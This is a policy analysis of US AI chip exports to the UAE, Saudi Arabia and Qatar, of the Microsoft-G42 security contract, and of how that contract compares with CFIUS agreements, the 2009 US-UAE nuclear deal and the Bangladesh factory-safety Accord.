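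In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on chips and model weights. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed a programme under which BIS could approve foreign data centres in advance.

Policy has also been inconsistent within the Trump administration. The day before Microsoft announced its September licences, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips. Commerce approved GB300s for G42 and Humain later the same month. In July 2026 it relaxed the rules for the UAE, and in November it tightened the rules for Chinese customers worldwide.

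BIS can make such changes quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The July rule took effect on the day BIS announced it. This speed helps if officials discover that chips are being diverted from a data centre to China, but it also means a future administration could drop a safety condition in a day, without asking Congress or the Gulf governments. Gulf companies therefore have to decide whether to spend heavily on compliance without knowing whether the next commerce secretary will care about it.

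### Business and political ties

Critics doubt that the Trump administration would punish G42 even if it found a serious breach. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company Trump's family had recently started, for $500 million. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing in July 2026 that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

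Another Abu Dhabi company, the state-backed investor MGX, used a digital currency from World Liberty for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. In the July rule, BIS said it would "favorably review" applications for chips and servers that involve MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Whatever its reason, BIS made its threat to refuse MGX a licence less believable by promising favourable review in advance.

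The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty executives. He called the change "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres.

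Kessler's answer is relevant but covers only his own conversations. The public evidence shows that people who gained from the chip decisions had paid a company linked to the president, but not that the payments caused the decisions. The war is a plausible alternative explanation, because Emirati forces had carried out dozens of strikes on Iran, and the UAE's requests for better treatment had been less successful before the war.

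That explanation also raises doubts about enforcement. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that helping against Iran does not prove that the UAE can keep a data centre secure. If the US government gave G42 chips partly to reward an ally, it would probably hesitate to take them away over a missing audit report while the war continued. The November rule is some evidence against this, because BIS restricted a profitable business with Chinese customers four months after relaxing the rules for the UAE, though it kept the exemption for approved UAE recipients.

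### What the licences leave out

The known licence conditions cover who has physical access to the chips, who uses them and where they go. They would not stop the approved biotechnology firm from training a model that turned out to be good at designing toxins. BIS restricts exports when a party knows that the goods will help make biological or chemical weapons, so a firm that set out to build a weapon would be breaking the law, but one that only failed to test its model might not be.

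The November repeal also removed the special control on exporting the weights of very capable models. BIS had decided which models the control covered mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, not by testing for dangerous abilities. But the control would have let officials ask how a company planned to protect a model abroad. BIS may still require such protection in individual licences.

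BIS could probably go further and require a developer to test whether a model can help people work with pathogens before training a larger one on exported chips. It has wide discretion over licence conditions, though its staff would need help from people who know how to run such tests. In the UAE, however, G42 and eight of the largest American technology companies can now get chips without a licence, so there would be no licence to attach this condition to.

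## How other agreements bind companies for a public purpose

A contract can give a government or another outsider the right to inspect and enforce even where no export licence applies. American security agreements with foreign investors do this by making the US government a party. In a 2009 nuclear agreement, the UAE itself accepted duties covering its whole territory. In Bangladesh, clothing brands let trade unions take them to arbitration over unsafe factories.

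### Security agreements with foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. If it finds a security risk, it can negotiate an agreement to reduce it or refer the deal to the president, who can block it. Emirati investors accounted for 61, or 9%, of the full notices filed from 2023 to 2025, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025.

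The companies owe their duties directly to the US government, because federal agencies sign the agreements. Depending on the deal, an agreement may limit who can use a network, or require a security officer and a board member whom the government has approved. Officials can check compliance through inspections, outside monitors and independent audits, and can require companies to report suspected violations. An official who doubts a company's access records can ask to see them, whereas under the IGAA she would first have to persuade another company to act.

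T-Mobile, a mobile phone company with a large German shareholder, signed such an agreement in 2018 while merging with its rival Sprint. CFIUS concluded that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly, and that this harmed national security. It fined T-Mobile $60 million, the committee's largest penalty ever. T-Mobile replied that technical problems had affected a few requests for information from law enforcement agencies, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024).

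The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of T-Mobile's annual revenue of about $80 billion, and the public learned of it three years after the breaches ended. CFIUS has since raised the maximum penalty from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, or in some cases the full value of the transaction, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*. CFIUS can also reopen its review of the deal or ask a court for an order, but members of the public can only send it tips.

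A smaller case may be more useful for thinking about G42. The majority shareholders of an unnamed company had all its independent directors removed, which left the security director's post vacant and the board's security committee unable to function. CFIUS fined the company $8.5 million, though it did not report that any secret had leaked as a result. In another 2024 case, the companies failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary. They paid up to $18 million, and the foreign buyer agreed to give up its stake in the subsidiary.

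Many breaches end without a penalty, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2024, which records 242 agreements and conditions under supervision, 79 site visits and four penalties. For first-time, accidental and harmless breaches, agencies often just send a letter. In 2025 they made only 40 visits for 234 agreements and found breaches during some of those visits, but CFIUS reported no fines, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, another law firm's summary, notes that CFIUS may have imposed fines that it did not disclose. The Trump administration has also said that it prefers agreements with concrete steps and an end date to permanent duties. Such agreements would suit a one-off sale of assets better than a data centre that takes new customers every week.

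Outsiders see little of this system. The law generally requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, and CFIUS named T-Mobile only after the company had disclosed its agreement. A CFIUS-style contract would therefore give the US government more power over G42, but the public might not learn anything from it.

The main difference from the Gulf deals is that CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American businesses, whereas Microsoft invested American money in an Emirati one, G42. The companies that CFIUS supervises usually have staff, property and customers in the United States, where inspectors and courts can easily reach them. An official who wanted to inspect a data hall in Abu Dhabi would need the UAE's co-operation, whatever G42 had signed.

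### The UAE's nuclear agreement

In March 2008 the UAE published a policy of not enriching uranium or reprocessing used reactor fuel. Both processes have civilian uses but can also produce material for nuclear weapons. At that point the policy was a public pledge, like G42's later statement that it would choose the American side over the Chinese one.

The United States and the UAE signed a nuclear co-operation agreement in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to turn the UAE's pledge into a legal duty. The final text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 2009) forbids the UAE to possess enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory. No earlier American partner had accepted such a ban in an agreement of this type. Congress had a set period to block the agreement and did not. It took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's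 *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

The duty belongs to the UAE itself, and the ban covers its whole territory, including sites with no American equipment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, check all nuclear activity in the country. The UAE had to accept the agency's wider inspection powers before Washington would license any exports. If the agency stopped inspecting, the United States could send its own inspectors, whom the UAE could not unreasonably reject.

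No court has automatic authority over disputes about the US-UAE nuclear co-operation agreement, so the two governments have to negotiate or agree on another method. If the UAE seriously broke the main terms, the United States could stop co-operating and demand the return of what it had supplied, paying fair market value. It would first have to consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the UAE time to fix it. The agreement lasts 30 years, but the main controls continue for as long as the nuclear material or equipment stays in the country. Export law gives the Commerce Department no comparable right to buy back chips from Saudi Arabia.

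In return, the United States promised to try to keep the UAE supplied with reactor fuel. It also confirmed that no other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons would get better terms, and agreed to discuss changes if one did. If Washington asked the UAE to accept a binding limit on AI, the UAE would probably want a similar assurance about Saudi Arabia.

Ten days after the agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean group led by the power company KEPCO to build four reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. The ban on enrichment applied regardless of the supplier's nationality. The reactors now produce electricity, and the United States is not publicly known to have accused the UAE of breaking the agreement or to have used its right of return.

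The United States and the UAE signed their nuclear agreement despite limited trust. *US-UAE Nuclear Cooperation* (Stein, 2009) described concern about the UAE's lax export controls and its relationship with Iran. American officials have had similar worries about the UAE and China since 2023, but the nuclear case shows that such doubts do not rule out a binding agreement.

Nuclear facilities are much easier to inspect than computation. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and a country that has renounced enrichment has hardly any innocent reason to build one. Inspectors can also count and seal fuel assemblies. A computing cluster, however, can analyse hospital scans and train a dangerous model on the same day, with no visible change to the building. Governments could apply the nuclear approach more easily to chips, which a supplier can take back, than to model weights, which a thief can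 copy.

The UAE also gave up an industry it did not have, and it could buy nuclear fuel abroad. Giving up something comparable in AI would be a greater sacrifice, because the UAE already trains AI models and wants to build much of its economy on them. No international agency has experience and agreed methods for inspecting AI like those the IAEA has for nuclear inspections.

### Factory safety in Bangladesh

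In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands had been monitoring the safety of their suppliers for years. Clean Clothes Campaign's *History Bangladesh Safety Accord* describes this monitoring as controlled by the companies, with no transparency, no role for workers and no binding commitments. The campaigners were already trying to get brands to sign a stronger agreement before the collapse, and Gap had refused in 2012.

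Within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse, brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). The brands did not own the factories, so they promised to make their suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs on a fixed schedule. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. The brands also had to agree to prices, loans or other help that made the repairs affordable. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year for the inspection programme.

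A committee with equal numbers of union and company members, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, chose a chief inspector who could not work for any of them. The committee could not interfere with how the inspector scheduled visits or published reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Each factory's report had to be public within six weeks. If the inspector found a severe and immediate danger, he had to tell the factory, the workers' representatives and the unions at once.

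Either side could bring a dispute to the committee, which had 21 days to decide it, and could then appeal its decision to binding arbitration. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered both cases and describes them in *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims. They let the brands stay anonymous but published basic information about the cases and edited versions of their orders. Both brands settled before the main hearing, planned for March 2018.

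One of the two brands agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work, according to IndustriALL. The unions had argued that the brand did not make its factories fix hazards in time. The repair money went to the factories concerned, but at most about $13,000 per factory could hardly have paid for every repair. In July 2018 the unions reported in IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) that both brands had met their settlement terms. The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord.

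The first case took two years from filing to closure, so arbitration was probably no faster for the unions than it would be for Microsoft. But the unions had no sales to the brands to lose by bringing a claim, whereas Microsoft would risk its sales to G42.

The inspections continue under a successor agreement, which is also legally binding, and the RMG Sustainability Council has run them since 2020. By June 2026 inspectors had recorded 156,325 safety problems at 1,773 factories and confirmed that the factories had fixed 81% of them, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Nearly two-fifths of the problems came to light after a factory's first inspection, which is a good reason not to rely on a single audit. For fire alarms and fire suppression systems, inspectors had confirmed only a little over half of the repairs, more than thirteen years after the Accord began.

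The number of confirmed repairs is impressive, although these figures don't show how many factories would have improved anyway. The inspectors may be less independent now because factory owners have seats on the council. Twelve years after the collapse, labour groups that had signed the original Accord as witnesses warned that conditions could "backslide into disaster", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour groups warn factory safety risks backsliding into disaster*.

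Several of the Accord's strengths would be hard to copy in a data centre. Garment workers can see a cracked wall or a locked exit and report it, and their unions have an obvious interest in acting. The future victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can't organise in this way because they don't know who they are. Inspectors also had established standards for exits and wiring, whereas experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous. And a brand that buys from hundreds of factories can replace one of them more easily than Microsoft could replace G42.

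### How the IGAA compares

| | CFIUS agreements | 2009 nuclear agreement | Bangladesh Accord | IGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Companies, to the US government | The UAE and the United States, to each other | Brands, to unions and the other signatories | G42 and Microsoft, to each other; both also give assurances to their own governments |
| Who can inspect? | US agencies; outside monitors and auditors if the terms provide for them | The IAEA, with the United States as a substitute | An independent inspector | Microsoft, according to press reports |
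| Who can enforce it? | The US government | Either government, mostly without a court | Unions or brands, through arbitration | Microsoft, through arbitration; rights for outsiders unknown |
| What is public? | Statistics and short accounts of penalties | The full text | The full text and factory reports | Summaries by the companies and the press |
| What happened after a breach? | Some fines, many cases without one | No publicly known breach | Two cases, both settled | No publicly known breach or penalty |

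The IGAA is most like the CFIUS agreements in subject matter and most like the Accord in legal form, since it is a private contract with arbitration. But no government is known to have signed it, as the US government signs CFIUS agreements, and it has no known equivalent of the unions' right to bring a claim under the Accord.

### Changes to a contract like the IGAA

Microsoft and G42 could publish the main text and keep a confidential annex for details that would help an attacker, such as guard schedules and network plans. The US government did something similar in 2009, when it published the nuclear agreement and gave Congress the classified intelligence separately. If the definitions were public, outsiders could tell which customers counted as Chinese firms. They would also notice if the companies later relaxed the definition, provided the contract required the companies to publish amendments.

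An independent auditor would need protection from the companies that pay for the work. The contract could have the two governments approve the auditor and let the companies dismiss the auditor only for misconduct or incompetence. Owners can disable an oversight body by removing its members, as the $8.5 million CFIUS case showed, so the contract should also treat a post left vacant beyond a short period as a breach. The auditor could send full reports to both governments and publish a short summary.

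The contract could also cover catastrophic risks by binding G42 to a fixed version of its frontier safety framework and requiring the auditor to bring in people who can test models for biological and cyber abilities. The tests might be imperfect, but someone outside G42 would see the results before a model is released.

An outsider's right to enforce the contract would matter most when Microsoft had a commercial reason to overlook a breach. The contract could give the Commerce Department its own right to bring a claim. The department's best opportunity to demand this is probably April 2027, when G42 needs its licence-free access renewed. Commerce might also overlook a breach for diplomatic reasons, so a second enforcer would be useful. A non-profit with technical staff could play the unions' role, though it would need money for lawyers and access to the auditor's findings. The contract should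 let the arbitrators order repairs as well as payments, because a payment alone would not fix a security gap.

The contract should set a deadline for reporting incidents, because the parties could dispute what "promptly" means. It could require G42 to tell both governments and the developer of any affected model within, say, 24 hours of discovering a suspected theft of weights, and to send a fuller account later. The duty should also cover an AI agent that attacks outside systems, even if no intruder was involved. The contract could also set a lower penalty for breaches that a company reports itself, as BIS usually does.

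The Accord's brands had to impose its terms on factories that had not signed it, and a data-centre operator could do the same with tenants and resellers. For example, Humain could rent space to Nebius only if Nebius accepted the customer checks, let the auditor in and put the same terms in its contracts with its own customers. A small tenant would probably accept, but a developer that fills a whole site could refuse, and Humain would lose a lot of rent by evicting it. The contract therefore needs a smaller sanction that an operator would be willing to use, such as suspending one training job until the auditor has seen the model's test results.

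## Whether company terms displace obligations between governments

Even a much stricter contract would bind only Microsoft, G42 and whoever else agreed to its terms. Governments could accept duties that cover every data centre in a country. A contract that already seems to deal with the problem may displace such duties by making governments less inclined to accept them. It could also have the opposite effect by showing governments what to ask each other for.

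### What the governments have promised each other

The United States and the UAE announced their AI Acceleration Partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to "a set of joint commitments" to protect sensitive technology but does not list them. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' document of the same title (2025) uses the same wording. Both also refer vaguely to efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure".

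The White House gave slightly more detail, saying that the UAE would fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE would also "further align their national security regulations" with those of the United States and protect American technology from diversion. So the UAE may well have promised the US government directly that it would prevent chips from being diverted.

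The legal force of that promise is unclear. The Commerce Department called the partnership a framework, while the State Department later called it an agreement signed in May 2025 and described the American commitments in it as "ironclad". That word is political and doesn't settle whether a breach would violate international law.

The governments were supposed to set up a working group within 30 days. Its first interagency meeting took place ten months later, on 26 March 2026, according to a State Department release republished by UAE Preferred, a website that promotes US-UAE business ties. Officials discussed export controls, investment screening and G42's Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). The United States promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The Emirati side wanted closer alignment with American standards while preserving its "sovereign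 decision-making".

The same release mentions that G42 was improving the RTE to meet "jointly agreed security and governance requirements". If the two governments agreed on those requirements, they have worked out much more detail than their public statements suggest. The phrase could also refer to terms that G42 agreed with American officials or companies.

Saudi Arabia's foreign minister and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed a Strategic AI Partnership on 19 November 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). Their *Joint Statement* (2025) covers chips, AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment. They also wanted to "deepen shared security commitments" but named none. The House Republican Policy Committee describes the deal as a memorandum of understanding with safeguards for American technology.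 Such a memorandum may not be legally binding.

Pax Silica is a wider American initiative on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025, and the UAE joined on 14 January 2026. Talks with Saudi Arabia were then at an early stage, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories use the verbs "believe", "seek" and "intend", and Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* calls the text non-binding. Their closest statement to an AI safety commitment is that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity.

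On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members, including the UAE and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They declared a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure they should protect (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems (The Tribune, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*). The signatories worry about theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors (quoted in The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

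The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). That group could consider dangerous abilities in models, but the threats described so far come from thieves and hostile states. In their public statements about these agreements, the governments have not addressed the separate problem of an approved customer getting help with a pathogen from a properly licensed model.

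### Whether a company's promise binds its state

Suppose G42 gives a supplier to China's military access to American chips. The United States could hold the UAE responsible under international law only if that access breached a duty the UAE owed the United States, and if the breach was the UAE's own conduct.

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out when conduct is attributed to a state. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and although its articles are not a treaty, international courts rely on them heavily. A state is responsible for its organs, such as ministries and the army, and for companies that use governmental powers given to them by law, such as a private firm running a prison. It is also responsible for companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct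 it later adopts as its own.

State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. Humain's conduct is therefore not automatically Saudi Arabia's, even though the state controls both of its shareholders and its chairman is the crown prince, who is also prime minister. The Commerce Department's July 2026 rule in the Federal Register likewise treats state-owned companies separately from government agencies.

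Control is also hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for all the rebels' violations, because the evidence did not show effective control over the operations concerned. With G42, a court might have to decide whether Sheikh Tahnoon gave an order on the state's behalf, as national security adviser, or only to run the company, as its chairman.

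Even if G42's conduct counted as the UAE's, its contract with Microsoft would not be a treaty. Britain made a similar claim about a concession that Iran signed with a British oil company in 1933, after Britain had taken their dispute to the League of Nations. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also an agreement between the two governments. The International Court of Justice rejected this in 1952 because Britain was not a party to the contract. The case for treating the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA) as a treaty is even weaker, since neither the US nor the UAE government is known to have signed it.

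A government can bind itself with a public statement, but only if the speaker is entitled to speak for the state and intends a legal commitment. In 1974 the same court held that France had to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had publicly announced that it would. The UAE Embassy lists the IGAA beside Pax Silica in a framework of "interlocking commitments" that it says should give American policymakers confidence. The embassy is endorsing the contract, but its statement would be hard to read as a promise that the UAE itself will perform what G42 agreed to do.

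The United States could avoid most of these difficulties if the UAE had promised to prevent diversion. The UAE would then break its own promise if it failed to supervise G42 properly, no matter who had let the military supplier in. The White House's summary of the May 2025 deal suggests that the UAE made such a promise, but doesn't specify how strict it is or what happens if the UAE breaks it.

### What Saudi and Emirati rules require at home

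Gulf governments can also regulate AI without promising anything to Washington. Saudi Arabia's National AI Risk Management Framework, released in April 2026, covers Humain too. The law firm Gowling WLG says the framework is guidance and does not set rules for testing models.

An organisation first describes its AI system and lists the risks in seven categories, including deliberate misuse for cyberattacks, loss of human control and unintended behaviour. It then rates the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two ratings to get a score from 1 to 16. The highest impact rating, "catastrophic", covers threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data.

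This method can make a small chance of a mass-casualty attack look less serious than it is. Suppose Humain estimated a 0.5% chance each year that one of its ALLaM models would help someone carry out such an attack. Anything below 1% gets the lowest likelihood rating, so the score would be 1 × 4 = 4, which counts as "medium". All eight risks also come out as medium in the framework's example of a government office where staff check every memo a language model drafts. A risk gets the top score of 16 only if it is catastrophic and has at least a 50% chance of happening within a year.

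After scoring a risk, the organisation can avoid it, reduce it, accept it or pass part of it to someone else, for example through a contract, but it keeps its own governance duties. It then formally decides whether to approve, limit or stop the system. Gowling WLG expects the framework to influence future enforcement but does not mention a penalty for ignoring it. Humain would do its own scoring.

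The UAE's 2024 charter of AI principles is not legally binding. Its data protection law covers personal data that AI systems use, and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, has more detailed rules on such data. For chips, the more relevant body is the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation, which the UAE set up to prevent unauthorised transfers of goods with both civilian and military uses. The UAE's ambassador to Washington described the office's work and the companies' own safeguards in an opinion piece for Fox News. None of these rules is known to require developers to test whether a model can help with weapons before releasing it.

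### Four hypotheses

Company terms could affect state obligations in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Displacement | Governments drop or avoid duties on subjects that a contract covers, and officials point to the contract as a reason |
| Complement | Governments adopt duties of their own, and the companies' controls help to carry them out |
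| Temporary bridge | Terms from the contract later appear in law or in an agreement between states, and the contract matters less |
| No difference | Governments avoid safety duties whether or not companies have promised anything |

Members of Congress came closest to warning that company terms might displace obligations between governments. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, told Reuters that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing on the Microsoft deal. He doubted that "the right guardrails" were in place against Chinese espionage, as Free Malaysia Today reported.

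That July he and John Moolenaar, who chaired the select committee on China, wrote to the White House to object to a fast-moving transfer of sensitive technology without "clearly defined regulations in place" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wanted an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before any technology moved, and much stronger safeguards for the deal's second phase. They also wanted the United States to decide, with Congress involved, "if, when, how and with whom" it would share model weights and GPUs.

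The chairmen were concerned about China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) pointed out that the UAE's president had recently discussed AI in Beijing. The chairmen did not ask for a treaty with the UAE or mention the risk that a model could help an approved customer build a weapon. The letter is therefore evidence that legislators did not want a private contract to replace public export rules, but it is weaker evidence about obligations between governments.

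The UAE Embassy presents company and government promises as complementary. It describes the IGAA as setting "binding standards" and lists it alongside the state's Pax Silica membership. The UAE government wants more American chips, so its embassy has good reason to make all these promises look like one solid system.

Brad Smith expected the contract to be an interim step toward general rules. In May 2024 he told Reuters he suspected the process would end in "a regulatory regime or trade export control approach" that applied broadly, beyond Microsoft and G42. Microsoft's executives said they would welcome a debate on a new legal framework. A company that has already paid for strict controls can gain from a general rule, because its competitors must then pay for them too.

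The fourth hypothesis, that company terms make no difference, is an inference from the Trump administration's priorities, not something the administration has argued. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it wrote that this would promote "continued American AI dominance" and that it would keep supporting exports of American AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reads Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to promote American technology, partly to contain Chinese alternatives. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* concludes that Washington puts its own lead and larger markets first. If the fourth hypothesis is right, a buyer's willingness to test models for dangerous abilities was never an important part of the bargain.

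### What the order of events suggests

The US government became more active on chips and customers after Microsoft signed the IGAA. In the week of Smith's interview, McCaul and other legislators advanced a bill to give officials clearer power over exports of AI models. That September, Commerce gave Microsoft a licence with a training ban much like the one in the contract. The January 2025 rule on chips and weights followed, then the May 2025 partnership with the UAE. If company terms displaced obligations between governments, we would expect roughly the opposite, although Washington's fear of China might have produced the same rules without any contract.

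Smith's forecast was partly right, because the November 2026 rule on remote access limits Chinese customers' use of data centres worldwide. But this is an American export rule, and the UAE has no obligations to the United States under it. The January 2025 rule, which looked even more like the broad regime Smith expected, never took full effect.

The July 2026 rule is the best evidence that company terms displace obligations between governments. G42 already had the RTE, which officials from both governments had called a "gold-standard framework" in March. Commerce then freed G42 from individual licences, giving up its usual opportunity to attach conditions. Someone could reasonably conclude that voluntary controls had replaced legal ones.

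That conclusion is questionable because Commerce did not mention the IGAA or the RTE when it explained its decision, and because it gave the same access to the UAE's ministries and armed forces, which are not known to have promised Microsoft anything. Company controls may have reassured officials, but Commerce evidently did not require them of everyone. In UAE Preferred's *G42 Receives Approval for US Chip Exports* (2025), the UAE's ambassador likewise attributed G42's earlier approval to "sustained engagement between both governments".

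Comparing the UAE with Saudi Arabia gives a better test. The partners of Saudi Arabia's Humain have announced nothing similar to the IGAA, yet the public US–Saudi statement is vaguer than the Emirati one and doesn't mention diversion or a working group. If the IGAA had displaced state obligations in the UAE, one would expect Saudi Arabia to have accepted more of them.

Qatar fits the same pattern. On 23 November 2026 the United States announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company, according to Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). QAI's share could be nearly three times what G42 or Humain received in 2025. Qatar had signed the San Francisco Declaration eight days before the announcement, but there is no public sign that it accepted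 a duty on severe risks from AI models.

So governments have been silent about these risks both where a company agreement like the IGAA exists and where none is known, which favours the fourth hypothesis. But three countries are a small sample, and the same American administration dealt with all of them. The UAE's deal may also have set a low standard that Saudi Arabia and Qatar followed, in which case the IGAA could have had an effect outside the UAE.

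The United States and Saudi Arabia do set formal obligations for other dangerous technologies. In July 2026, eight months after their AI partnership, they signed an agreement on civil nuclear energy. Rubio said the next day that any such agreement would include safeguards and go to Congress, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rubio* (2026). American law has required both for nuclear exports for decades, but no comparable law requires a president to demand safety obligations from a country that buys AI chips. This legal difference may explain the governments' different treatment of nuclear energy and AI better than anything in the companies' contracts does.

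The administration is also willing to impose burdens on companies when it cares about the subject, as its remote-access rule shows. The Emirati government has been cautious too, insisting on sovereign decision-making. The most likely explanation is that the governments wanted protection against China and paid little attention to what approved users could do with the models.

On security, the complement hypothesis fits best. Washington sets requirements, and G42's locks, logs and customer checks help meet them. The companies may also influence those requirements. Company representatives attended the March meeting of the US–UAE working group, and G42, Core42 and the investment firm MGX joined the UAE's delegation to a Pax Silica summit, according to the UAE Embassy. The companies could help officials write rules that work in a data centre or persuade them that no further rules are necessary,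 and outsiders couldn't tell which from the delegation list.

### Research on whether private rules prevent public ones

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett built an economic model of displacement in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In the model, companies first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and demand a law, which costs them time and money. If they do organise, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. In simplified form, consumers organise when:

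benefit of the expected law − benefit of the voluntary cuts > cost of organising

Suppose the law would be worth $100 million to consumers and organising would cost them $30 million (both invented numbers). The companies can prevent the law by offering voluntary cuts worth the difference, $70 million. If organising cost $60 million, they would only need to offer cuts worth $40 million. Above $100 million, they would not have to offer anything. So people get less protection when it is harder for them to organise.

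Displacement is not always bad in this model. If organising costs consumers $30 million, they end up with $70 million with or without a law, and companies avoid paying for a lobbying fight. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which voluntary cuts leave everyone at least as well off as a law would, once the cost of influencing policy is included.

They tested part of the model with data on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. Using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, they found that companies cut releases more when the threat grew. This supports the view that companies regulate themselves under pressure, but the data do not show how many laws the cuts prevented, which would be more useful here.

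The model fits the Gulf deals surprisingly well. The Commerce Department and Congress were organised and worried about China, and G42 and Microsoft gave them detailed promises about Chinese firms. The future victims of an engineered pathogen can't organise, and the companies' known terms do little for them. But the same pattern would appear if G42 gave Washington what it asked for, and Washington did not ask about pathogens. The model also assumes a single government that can pass a law. A treaty needs two governments to agree, so campaigning for a treaty has a lower expected benefit than campaigning for a law.

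In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz used survey experiments to test how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affect support for government regulation. They surveyed voters, activists and government officials, whose demands can lead to environmental rules, and varied the details of the programmes that participants read about. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want stricter public rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

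This is the best available evidence that displacement can happen, because random assignment lets the researchers attribute the change in opinion to the programmes. The result for officials matters most here because they negotiate chip deals and hardly any voters have heard of the IGAA.

The effect may well be weaker in the Gulf, for three reasons. The IGAA covers one partnership, and other companies have not visibly copied it, so it is far from an industry-wide programme. Participants in the experiments judged pollution, a familiar problem that governments have regulated for decades. The researchers measured support for rules, but a minister who wants an obligation may still fail to get another state to accept it. On the other hand, the terms of the Gulf deals are mostly secret, and an official who hears only that a "binding" agreement exists may assume it covers more than it does.

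### What would show causation

The most direct evidence of displacement would be a record of the negotiations. Displacement would be hard to deny if an early American draft of the May 2025 agreement had included a duty to test models and someone had crossed it out, noting that Microsoft's contract already covered it. Testimony from the negotiators would be nearly as good. No such draft, note or testimony is publicly known. Some members of Congress may know more, because since 2023 American law has required the executive branch to send Congress many significant non-binding agreements as well as binding ones.

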